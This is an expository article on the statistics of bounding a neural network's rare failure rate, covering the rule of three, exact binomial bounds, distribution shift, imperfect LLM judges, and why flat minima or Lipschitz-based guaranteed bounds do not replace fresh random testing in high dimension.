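# How Many Samples It Takes to Bound a Neural Network's Rare Failures, and Whether Flatness Can Replace Them

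## Failure rates, sampling and flat minima

A neural network's failure rate is the share of its inputs on which its output counts as a failure. Even a tiny failure rate can matter when millions of people use the network, so whoever has to vouch for it wants an upper bound on that rate. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and count the failures. Rarer failures take more runs to bound, so researchers have looked for properties of the network that might replace some of the testing. The best-known candidate is flatness, which roughly means that the network's performance on its training data hardly changes when its parameters change slightly.

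### The failure rate

A failure rate makes sense only relative to an input distribution, which fixes how likely each input is to turn up. Write $D$ for that distribution, $M$ for the network, and $C$ for a checker that returns 1 when an output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure set $F$ contains every input $x$ with $C(M(x)) = 1$, and the failure rate $p$ is the probability that a random input lands in it:

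$$p = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}(x \in F) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big).$$

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses this form for AI systems whose rare failures would be catastrophic. Reliability engineers work with the same quantity. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) defines failure as a score above a threshold, where each score may require a long simulation or a physical experiment.

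If a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs errs on one photograph in a million ($p = 10^{-6}$), a tester who tries it on 1,000 random photographs will see no errors 99.9% of the time. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times $p$, so a service that feeds it a billion photographs a day should expect about 1,000 errors daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the load on deployed language models at billions of queries a day. For failure probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible.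 That judgement depends on how much computation each query takes, and would be different for a small image classifier that runs in microseconds.

The number $p$ depends on the network, the distribution and the checker. Changing the checker can reverse the ranking of two models. In the prompt stress tests just mentioned, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs and Google's Gemma almost none, but Gemma had the higher rate of failing to refuse, at 14.14%. An estimate made under one distribution may mean very little under another, which is why the Alignment Research Center treats the choice of $D$ as a problem in its own right. A language model can also give a harmless answer to a query on one run and a harmful answer to the same query on the next. Jones and colleagues handle this by giving each query its own probability of eliciting the bad behaviour, so that $p$ is the average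 of those probabilities over $D$. Another option is to treat the random seed as part of the input, which leaves the definition above unchanged.

A fresh test is an evaluation on inputs that played no part in training or choosing the model.

### Estimators, worst cases and dimension

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess. Dividing the number of failures by the number of trials $n$ is one estimator of $p$. "Always answer zero" is another, and on a flawless model nothing beats it. To rule out that sort of cheap success, statisticians often judge an estimator by its worst case. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, a set of lecture notes, defines the minimax risk as the lowest maximum risk that any estimator can reach. For squared error in estimating a failure rate it reads

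$$R_n = \inf_{\hat p}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The expectation is the average squared error of the estimator $\hat p$ on one problem $P$, with $n$ samples. The supremum is that estimator's worst average error over all problems in the class $\mathcal{P}$, and the infimum is the smallest worst-case error over all estimators. The minimax rate is the speed at which $R_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The same definition works for other targets, such as a whole function instead of the single number $p$. A lower bound on a minimax rate applies to every possible method. A poor rate means that $\mathcal{P}$ contains some very hard problems, but a particular problem in the class may be easy.

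Dimension matters because the number of regions to sample grows exponentially with it. If an input has $d$ coordinates, each between 0 and 1, dividing every axis into ten equal parts produces $10^d$ cells. That is 100 cells for two coordinates and ten billion for ten. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so its input space has $10^{784}$ cells. If a function may do something different in each cell, learning it everywhere takes at least one sample per cell. Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality in his work on dynamic programming. Here the term means that the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with dimension.

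Smoothness reduces the number of samples needed, but that number still grows quickly with dimension. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) restates Charles Stone's classical result that if the unknown function has smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of well-behaved derivatives), the best worst-case mean squared error from $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions shrinks as $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a typical error of 0.1 with $s = 2$ takes about $10^4$ samples in four dimensions, $10^7$ in ten and $10^{52}$ in a hundred.

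Real data rarely fill the cube. Photographs, for example, occupy a thin part of the space of all pixel grids, and far fewer coordinates might describe that part. The ambient dimension $d$ is the number of coordinates in an input, and the intrinsic dimension $m$ is the number needed to describe where the data lie.

### Sharpness, with one parameter

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to lower the training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong outputs over the training examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the training loss and the average loss over the whole input distribution.

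A network with a single parameter $\theta$ might have the training loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac{a}{2}\theta^2$, a parabola with its minimum at zero. The slope at $\theta$ is $a\theta$, and the curvature (the second derivative) is $a$ everywhere. Moving $\theta$ 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by $0.005a$, so a larger $a$ means a narrower parabola, where small changes in $\theta$ raise the loss more.

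Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly subtracts the slope times a step size $\eta$ from the parameter $\theta$. One step takes $\theta$ to $(1 - \eta a)\theta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $a = 5$, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With $a = 15$, each step also halves the distance but overshoots to the other side. At $a = 20$ the parameter bounces between two points forever, and at $a = 25$ every step multiplies its distance from the minimum by 1.5. In general, gradient descent cannot settle in a valley where $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$.

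A real network has millions of parameters or more, so the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, replaces $a$. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, and low sharpness is flatness. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calls a minimum stable when its sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, the same threshold as for the parabola. The calculation approximates the loss near the minimum as a many-dimensional parabola, but in experiments, sharpness often hovers around $2/\eta$ during training. Larger steps therefore tend to produce flatter solutions.

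### The case for flatness as assurance

The idea that flat solutions are better ones goes back to the 1990s. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, argued from precision, and developed the argument at length in the journal article *Flat Minima* (1997). Around a trained network they draw a box in weight space within which the training error stays tolerable. The width of the box along each axis tells how precisely one has to write down that weight. A weight that tolerates an error of 0.1 where another tolerates only 0.001 takes about 6.6 fewer bits, and over a million weights the saving is 6.6 million bits. A flat network is in this sense a simple one. (They also required the box to be equally flat in every direction, in terms of its effect on the outputs, and considered that condition essential. Later uses of the idea often drop it.)

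A counting argument shows that a network with a short description and no failures on enough random training examples very probably has a low failure rate on new inputs. If the code for describing networks is fixed before anyone looks at the data, at most $2^k$ networks have a description of exactly $k$ bits. A network with a failure rate above $q$ has probability at most $(1-q)^n$ of not failing on any of $n$ random training examples. So the probability that any $k$-bit network with a failure rate above $q$ does this is at most $2^k(1-q)^n$, which is negligible once $n$ is large compared with $k/q$.

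*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives another argument, based on margins. Small changes to a classifier's weights shift the boundaries between its classes. If these shifts don't change how the training points are classified, no boundary is close to those points.

Someone who wants to use flatness as assurance could argue, fairly persuasively, that a network that fits a lot of data, and still fits it when its weights change slightly, cannot depend on delicate cancellations between those weights. On this argument, the network has found a simple pattern, and simple patterns also hold between the training points. A rare pocket of failure looks like a finely tuned structure that small changes to the weights would destroy. They could add that gradient descent with large steps produces flatness without any extra procedure, and that anyone with the weights and the training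 data can measure it without drawing new test inputs.

There is experimental support too. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points, in a task where even the best possible classifier errs 9.27% of the time. On 120,000 test points the ordinary networks exceeded that floor by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and the networks from the search for flat minima by at most 0.25. The work that made the idea popular in deep learning is by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six image and speech networks in two ways, computing each step either from 256 examples or from a tenth of the training set. The large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They also led to much sharper minima: the worst rise in loss within a small box around the solution was between nine and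 more than two hundred times as large. (Even these sharp minima were steep only along a small subspace, around 5% of the whole, and fairly flat in most other directions.)

These are differences of a few percentage points in average accuracy. A network could gain all of them and still fail on one input in a thousand or one in a million, and neither experiment could have distinguished those two failure rates. The link between flatness and accuracy is also not universal. Fan and colleagues found that training on a lot of data leads to minima that are sharp when the loss is computed on a small part of that data, yet these minima generalize far better than the flat ones found by training on the small part alone. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes flatness as still "widely used as a desirable indicator of generalisation", but argues against a universal preference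 for it.

The doubtful step in using flatness to bound rare failures is inferring how the network behaves between training inputs from how it behaves on them. The training loss averages over just the training inputs, so a small weight change that affects the output only away from those inputs changes neither the loss nor the measured sharpness. Whether flatness is informative about rare failures therefore depends on how strongly the architecture ties the network's behaviour between training inputs to its behaviour on them.

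### Rate, guarantee and location

The number of samples needed depends on what they are for. A tester may want to know how often one finished model fails. A theorist may want a bound that covers a whole class of models at once. An engineer who hopes to repair or contain the failures needs to know where they occur. People often confuse these goals, which require very different numbers of samples.

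Measuring the failure rate $p$ of one fixed model with a fresh test takes on the order of $1/p$ samples, whatever the dimension of the input. It is like estimating the share of a map that is under water by throwing darts at random and counting those that land in water. The shape of the shoreline does not affect how many darts are needed.

A uniform guarantee is a bound that holds at once for every model in a class, including one chosen by looking at the same data. Training chooses a model this way, so good performance on the training data is weaker evidence than equally good performance on fresh data. For example, if 1,000 classifiers all guess at random between two labels on the same ten questions, the probability that at least one gets every answer right is about 62%. A bound that holds despite such selection has to account for the richness of the class. In the classical approach, the number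 of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension $v$, the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar put the number needed to estimate every model's error rate to within 0.05 at roughly $3{,}200\,v$. With the rough heuristic that $v$ equals the number of weights, a network of 10,000 weights would need 32 million examples.

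One way to try to reduce the number of samples needed is to consider only the flat networks, instead of all the networks that could fit the data. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most of the theory on this approach into bounds that cover the whole set of flat minima and PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern the average performance of randomly perturbed copies of a network. For bounds on the whole set, Liang and colleagues proved that flatness in two-layer networks does force the generalization gap towards zero as data accumulate, but the rate gets exponentially worse as the input dimension grows.

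Locating a network's failures requires finding the boundary between the inputs where it fails and the rest. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak studied how many queries it takes to find the boundary between two regions of a $d$-dimensional cube when a tester can choose each query based on all earlier answers. With noiseless answers and a boundary of smoothness $\alpha$, the volume on the wrong side of the estimated boundary shrinks no faster than $n^{-\alpha/(d-1)}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of queries. For $\alpha = 1$ and eleven dimensions, reducing that volume to 0.1 takes on the order of $10^{10}$ queries. A tester who cannot choose the queries needs about $10^{11}$, roughly as many as one who can would need in twelve dimensions.

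The number of fresh test samples needed to bound an image classifier's failure rate doesn't depend on how many coordinates the images have. Dimension matters for mapping where the classifier fails, so someone who argues that images have too many coordinates for any feasible test to bound the failure rate is confusing the two tasks. Skipping the fresh test because the model is flat replaces a direct measurement of that model with a claim about every flat model, and the number of samples needed to support that claim may depend on dimension.

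## Testing one fixed model: samples depend on the failure rate, not the dimension

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from $D$, runs a finished model on each of them and sees no failures. Each run had probability $1-p$ of going well, so the probability of a clean test was $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were equal to some limit $p_0$ or above it, that probability would be at most

$$(1-p_0)^n \le e^{-np_0}.$$

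The right-hand side falls to 5% at $n = \ln(20)/p_0$. Since $\ln 20 \approx 3$, about $3/p_0$ clean samples are enough to state with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $p_0$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, $n$ clean samples give a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$.

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million inputs takes about 3 million clean samples, and for once in a billion the number is 3 billion. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison, since 99% needs only $4.6/p_0$. For a limit of one in a thousand, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, arrives at 2,996 samples for 95% confidence. (The exact minimum is 2,995, because $e^{-np_0}$ slightly overstates the probability of a clean test.)

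The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of $p_0$ or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a model that passed is good, which also depends on how common bad models are. If a laboratory submits only bad models, for example, every pass is a mistake. Even so, a bound on the failure rate is much more informative than a statement that testing found no failures. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues for replacing such statements with bounds.

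### When the test turns up failures

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact bound for tests with failures in 1934. It is the failure rate $p_U$ at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have had only a 5% chance. With $k$ failures in $n$ samples, $p_U$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For $k=0$ the sum is $(1-p_U)^n$, as in the failure-free test. When failures are rare, $p_U$ is about $3.0/n$ with no failures, $4.7/n$ with one, $6.3/n$ with two and $17/n$ with ten. The bound is below the true rate only if the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures at that rate was less than 5%, and counts that low occur less than 5% of the time.

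The tester has to choose the sample size $n$ before testing. Someone who plans for 3 million samples without a failure, sees one and continues to 4.7 million gives a bad model two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing exceeds 5%. A test that allows one failure needs 4.7 million samples from the start. Repairing the fault that caused the failure produces a new model, so the count restarts at zero.

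Estimating $p$ costs far more than bounding it. The observed share of failures has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a 95% interval that extends a fraction $\epsilon$ of $p$ to either side takes

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{\epsilon^2\,p}$$

samples. For ±10% at $p = 10^{-6}$ this is about $3.8 \times 10^8$, enough to see some 384 failures. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, found the same growth in $1/p$ for simulated tests of self-driving software. They use a more cautious condition that does not approximate the error by a bell curve, and it gives $2 \times 10^9$ samples for the same precision. The inputs in their derivation are vectors with $d$ coordinates, but the required number of samples does not contain $d$.

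| Aim, at 95% confidence | Rate $10^{-3}$ | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, no failures seen | 3,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |
| Upper bound, one failure seen | 4,700 | 4.7 million | 4.7 billion |
| Upper bound, ten failures seen | 17,000 | 17 million | 17 billion |
| Estimate to within ±10% | 384,000 | 384 million | 384 billion |

### Why better statistics would not help

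One might hope that a cleverer analysis of the same test could get by with fewer samples. Consider two models. Model A never fails. Model B fails with probability $p_0$ and otherwise gives exactly the same outputs as A. With probability $(1-p_0)^n$, none of the $n$ random inputs lands in B's failure set, and then the test results for B are identical to those for A. So any procedure that certifies A will also certify B at least that often. Keeping this error to 5% requires

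$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p_0)},$$

which is exactly the number of samples that the failure-free test uses. Refusing to certify some flawless models gains very little. A procedure that turns away half of them at random still needs $2.3/p_0$ samples.

Srivastava proves a similar limit for estimates of the failure rate. If the rate is the same in testing and in use, any estimator has an average error of at least $\tfrac{p_0}{4}(1-p_0)^n$ on one of the two models. After $1/p_0$ samples, this lower bound is still about 9% of $p_0$.

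### Why choosing the inputs would not help either

Testers can try inputs that look suspicious instead of sampling at random, and can choose each one based on all the earlier results. Whether this helps depends on what they know about the failure set.

Suppose we divide the inputs into $1/p_0$ cells of equal probability, and the model fails on every input in one unknown cell and nowhere else. A query that finds no failure rules out only the cell it came from. If each cell is equally likely to be the failing one, querying $q$ different cells finds it with probability $qp_0$, so a 95% chance of finding it takes $0.95/p_0$ queries. For $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ that is 950,000 queries, compared with 3 million for random sampling, and the whole difference comes from never querying the same cell twice. No strategy can do better for every position of the failing cell, because the chance of finding it in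 $q$ queries, averaged over all positions, is at most $qp_0$.

Even that factor of three is available only to a tester who knows where the cells are. Srivastava removes this advantage with a hash function, which assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The model fails wherever this number is below $p_0$, so its failures are scattered throughout the input space. The chance that any of $m$ queries hits a failure is then at most $mp_0$, however the tester chooses them.

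Trained networks probably don't fail in such a patternless way, but the construction shows that to beat $1/p_0$, a tester must know something about the failures or look inside the model. For example, if the checker returns a score that varies smoothly with the input, one query also limits the score at nearby inputs. Rare-event sampling relies on similar clues to steer samples toward failures.

None of these formulas contains the dimension $d$. The checker turns each input into a single bit, whether the input has two coordinates or 784, so for a given failure rate the number of failures in $n$ samples follows the same binomial distribution. The last argument also holds whether its cells are intervals on a line or boxes in a 784-dimensional cube.

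High dimension can make a particular pocket of failures hard to hit. If inputs are uniform on a ten-dimensional cube and each side is divided into ten equal parts, a pocket that fills one of the $10^{10}$ cells has probability $10^{-10}$. But a tester who wants to show that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ doesn't need to find that pocket, because it adds only $10^{-10}$ to $p$.

### Road tests and language models

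The best-known application of these formulas is to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, treated every mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety with regard to deaths by test-driving before release.

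The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in that calculation. It covered them by running a service, and not in a test before release. Its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact bound for three failures is about 0.029 such crashes per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. Deaths alone are another matter. Even if none had occurred, the rule of three would give a bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national rate for human drivers. (Strictly, each software update in those years also made a new model.)

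Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency once a language model is in public use. To show that the expected number of failures over $N$ uses is below one, we must show that $p$ is below $1/N$, which by the rule of three takes $3N$ clean samples. A service with a billion queries a day would need three billion clean test queries to show this for a single day. A clean run on 1,000 queries, a common size for an evaluation set, only lowers the bound to 0.3%, which allows 3 million failures a day.

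### Reused inputs, repeated prompts and imperfect graders

All of this assumes a fresh test, and choosing a model by its test results breaks that assumption. If a developer tests 100 candidates, each with failure rate $p_0$, on the same $3/p_0$ inputs, about five will pass without a failure by luck. With $K$ such candidates, the probability that at least one passes is at most $K(1-p_0)^n$, so $\ln(20K)/p_0$ samples restore the 95% confidence. That is $7.6/p_0$ for 100 candidates and $16.8/p_0$ for a million. The required number of samples therefore grows only logarithmically with $K$, provided that the candidates were fixed before the test.

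Reusing a test set can require many more samples when the developer sees the individual failures and corrects the model accordingly. A model that stores the right answer to every test input passes without error but may fail on other inputs as often as before. Public benchmarks can have milder versions of this problem. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists contamination (test questions that end up in training data) and over-optimisation among the causes of distorted benchmark scores.

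The samples must also be independent. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 prompts and draws 3,000 outputs for each, 3 million in all. If one prompt in a thousand always elicits a harmful answer and the others never do, the failure rate is $10^{-3}$. But there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 prompts include no bad one, in which case the tester would see no failures and, by counting outputs, report a bound of $10^{-6}$. Since $p$ is an average over prompts, more outputs from the same prompts cannot make up for too few prompts. This is a realistic worry, because Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit harmful answers. Successive video frames from one drive are similarly dependent.

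A third assumption is that the checker recognises failures. For language models the checker is often another language model, known as a judge. Let TPR be the share of real failures that it flags and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The rate of flagged outputs is then

$$r = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,p.$$

Feng and colleagues use this equation to convert a limit on $p$ into a limit on $r$. They estimate both rates from a small set of human labels, then tighten the limit on $r$ to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, they use 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels to test whether a model fails less than 25% of the time.

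The method is impractical for very rare failures. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 1% of a flawless model's outputs, and a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ raises that share by less than 0.0001 percentage points. By Feng and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the FPR precisely enough for even a 50% chance of certifying the flawless model would take more than 30 billion human labels, while grading the whole test by hand would take 3 million.

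It makes more sense to have people review only the outputs the judge flags, here about 30,000 out of 3 million. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the TPR is known, missed failures raise the bound from $3/n$ to $3/(\mathrm{TPR}\cdot n)$, an increase of only about 11% when the TPR is 90%. But nobody can measure the TPR well for a kind of failure that has hardly ever occurred, and if the judge never flags that kind, this method will miss it no matter how many samples are drawn.

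### When deployment differs from the test

The bound on $p$ holds for the distribution that the tester sampled from. Let $f_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{deploy}}(x)$ be the probability densities of an input $x$ in testing and in deployment, and let $W$ be the largest value of the ratio $f_{\text{deploy}}(x)/f_{\text{test}}(x)$. Then

$$p_{\text{deploy}} = \int_F f_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,dx = \int_F \frac{f_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{f_{\text{test}}(x)}\,f_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx \;\le\; W\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

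If no input is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate at most doubles. If deployment includes inputs the test could never have produced, $W$ is infinite and there is no bound.

Srivastava gives the example of a car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose one test scene in a million has snow, every deployment scene does, and snowy scenes look alike in both. The ratio is then a million, so a test with no failures on 3 million scenes, which shows that $p_{\text{test}}$ is below $10^{-6}$, gives only $p_{\text{deploy}} \le 1$, which is true of any probability. We should expect no better, since the test will have included only about three snowy scenes.

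A better formula would not remove this limitation of the test. Srivastava's lower bound covers a model that always fails on a set of inputs with probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and $\delta$ in deployment, and never fails elsewhere. Any estimate of the deployment failure rate from $n$ test inputs then has a worst-case average error of at least $\tfrac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\delta = 0.5$ and 100,000 test inputs, the error is at least 0.11. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for failures. An attacker who finds an input that makes the model fail can submit it every time, so $p_{\text{deploy}}$ is 1 for that user, however small $p_{\text{test}}$ was.

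Testers can handle ordinary shifts by sampling from the conditions that matter. Three million snowy scenes would bound the failure rate in snow as tightly as three million mixed scenes bound the overall rate. Companies can also draw test inputs from a trial release, although Jones and colleagues point out that this does not protect against changes over time. Conditions can differ greatly even within one business. In Waymo's data, the human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, and the company adjusts its benchmarks to the parts of each city where its cars drive.

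Dimension can also affect the bound through the ratio $W$. Take black-and-white images of 784 pixels, where each pixel is independently white with probability 0.50 in the test and 0.51 in deployment. The eye can't see this difference, but an all-white image is about 5.5 million times ($1.02^{784}$) as likely in deployment. A test bound of $10^{-6}$ therefore becomes a deployment bound of 5.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is much too loose in this case. The ratio grows with the number of white pixels, so the worst possible failure set consists of the whitest images. If that set has probability $10^{-6}$ in the test, it has probability of only about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ in deployment.

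## Using smoothness for guaranteed bounds, and its cost in high dimension

Random testing uses only the checker's verdict. If the checker reports a failure when a score $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $T$, and there is a known limit on how fast the score can change between inputs, then a score far below $T$ also shows that all sufficiently close inputs are safe. Bernard and colleagues used this idea to build an algorithm whose bounds on $p$ hold with certainty, rather than with 95% confidence.

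### Splitting the cube

The inputs fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, and a Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the score can change:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \max_i |x_i - x'_i|.$$

If no coordinate moves by more than 0.01, for instance, the score moves by at most $0.01L$. In a cubic cell with sides of length $h$, every point is within $h/2$ of the centre $c$ in each coordinate, so its score is within $Lh/2$ of $g(c)$. One evaluation at the centre therefore gives the cell one of three labels:

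- inside the failure set, if $g(c) > T + Lh/2$
- outside it, if $g(c) < T - Lh/2$
- uncertain, in all other cases

The algorithm starts with the whole cube as one uncertain cell. In each round it splits each uncertain cell into $2^d$ smaller cells by halving it along every axis, then labels each smaller cell by evaluating $g$ at its centre. It never revisits a cell labelled inside or outside. The total probability of the inside cells is a lower bound $p^-$ on the failure rate, and adding the probability of the uncertain cells gives an upper bound $p^+$.

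Bernard and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional score that has $L \approx 1.61$, $T = 1.3$ and a true failure rate of 0.00208. The first round evaluates the score at 1/4 and 3/4. The score at 1/4 is about 0.79, low enough to label the left half of the interval as outside. After four rounds and eight evaluations, the only uncertain cell runs from 12/16 to 13/16, and $p$ must be between 0.0013 and 0.0035. (The paper gives 0.0025 as the upper bound, but that does not match the width of 0.0022 it reports.) Eight random tests would have shown no failures 98% of the time.

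To turn labels into bounds, the tester needs the probability of each cell. For uniform inputs, this is the cell's volume. For other distributions, the tester can estimate it from many random inputs without evaluating $g$ on any of them, which saves time when each evaluation is a long simulation. However, the estimate has sampling error, so the bounds are no longer completely certain.

### How fast the interval shrinks

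The method rests on three assumptions. The input distribution has density at most some constant $K$. The score has Lipschitz constant $L$. The third assumption, a level-set condition, is that there is a constant $M$ such that, for every $\delta > 0$, the inputs with scores within $\delta$ of $T$ fill a volume of at most $M\delta$. This excludes scores that stay near the threshold over a large region, where the tester would learn little from each evaluation. The tester must know $L$ or an upper bound on it, but doesn't need to know $K$ or $M$.

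These assumptions limit the number of uncertain cells. In an uncertain cell, the score at the centre is within $Lh/2$ of $T$, so the score anywhere in the cell is within $Lh$ of $T$. By the level-set condition, the uncertain cells have total volume at most $MLh$. Each has volume $h^d$, so there are at most $ML\,h^{-(d-1)}$ of them. Halving $h$ halves the bound on the uncertain probability but multiplies the bound on the number of uncertain cells by $2^{d-1}$, which is 4 in three dimensions and 512 in ten.

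With $C = ML$, the theorem for $d \ge 2$ is that $n$ evaluations give

$$p^+ - p^- \le 8\,C^{d/(d-1)}\,K\,n^{-1/(d-1)}.$$

In one dimension the boundary consists of a few points, and the width falls exponentially in $n$, to at most $2CK\,2^{-n/(2C)}$. The table omits constants for two or more dimensions and uses $C = K = 1$ for one dimension.

| Input dimension | Evaluations for a guaranteed interval of width $10^{-6}$ | Clean random tests for $p < 10^{-6}$ at 95% confidence |
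|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 40 | 3 million |
| 2 | $10^6$ | 3 million |
| 3 | $10^{12}$ | 3 million |
| 10 | $10^{54}$ | 3 million |
| 784 | $10^{4698}$ | 3 million |

So the guaranteed method is excellent for one input variable, competitive for two and hopeless for ten.

### Why no algorithm does better

Bernard and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent. Suppose the inputs are uniform, the threshold is 0 and the score is $g(x) = -x_1$. This score never exceeds 0, so $p = 0$, but it equals the threshold on the entire face of the cube where $x_1 = 0$.

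If an algorithm evaluates this score at $n$ points, we can line the face with $2n$ small cubes of side length $h = (2n)^{-1/(d-1)}$, and at least $n$ of them contain none of the evaluated points. In each of these empty cubes, we add a bump to the score, just high enough to lift it above the threshold near the cube's middle. The new score agrees with the old one at every evaluated point, so the algorithm returns the same interval for both. This holds even if the algorithm chooses each point based on earlier answers, because those answers are also the same. The new score fails on a volume proportional to $n h^d$, which is of order $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, so an interval that is correct for both scores must be at least that wide.

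The constants in the published proof are loose. Its bumps exceed the threshold only in a small core, which by the proof's estimate fills $3^{-d}$ of each cube's volume. As written, the proof shows only that a width of $10^{-6}$ in ten dimensions requires about $10^8$ evaluations. The bound is this weak because the bumps slope gently. Bumps ten times as steep put more than a third of each cube above the threshold, and the same argument then gives about $10^{47}$ evaluations.

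This worst case is a score that touches the threshold over a wide area. A model with a clear safety margin takes fewer evaluations to certify. If $L = 1$ and the score is at least 0.07 below $T$ everywhere, every cell with sides of 1/8 gets the label "outside", and the tester has proved that $p$ is exactly zero, which no number of random tests can do. The proof takes at most about 600 evaluations in three dimensions and about a billion in ten. In 784 dimensions it could take $10^{708}$, so even a comfortable margin doesn't make the method practical for images.

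### What certainty costs

Random testing would work on the bumpy model, because the $3/p_0$ rule depends only on the total probability of the bumps, not on how many there are.

A guaranteed bound must hold for every score that fits the evaluations, including one with a bump in every cell the tester has not checked. Ruling out all those bumps means checking nearly all of the failure set's $(d-1)$-dimensional boundary. A random test, by contrast, deals with a single model that was fixed before the tester drew the inputs. The model's bumps cannot depend on where those inputs fall, so the test can miss all of them only by chance, which the 5% error probability covers.

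Bounding $p$ with certainty therefore takes about as many samples as mapping the failure set. The exponent $1/(d-1)$ is the same one that Castro and Nowak found for locating a boundary of smoothness 1. For most purposes, it seems much better to accept a 5% risk of error, or a 0.1% risk with $6.9/p_0$ samples, than to require certainty.

### Adding smoothness to random tests

Smoothness can also make random testing more efficient. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the cube into $n$ cells of equal volume, draws one random input from each and uses the share of failures as the estimate of $p$. Suppose that inputs are uniform and that a fraction $q_i$ of cell $i$ lies in the failure set. The variance of the estimate is then

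$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i).$$

A cell entirely inside or outside the failure set contributes nothing, because its result is certain. Each cell that the boundary crosses contributes at most $1/(4n^2)$. The cells have a width of about $n^{-1/d}$, so a boundary with finite surface area crosses on the order of $n \cdot n^{-1/d}$ of them. The variance is then of order $n^{-1-1/d}$ and the typical error of order

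$$n^{-1/2 - 1/(2d)},$$

compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain random sampling.

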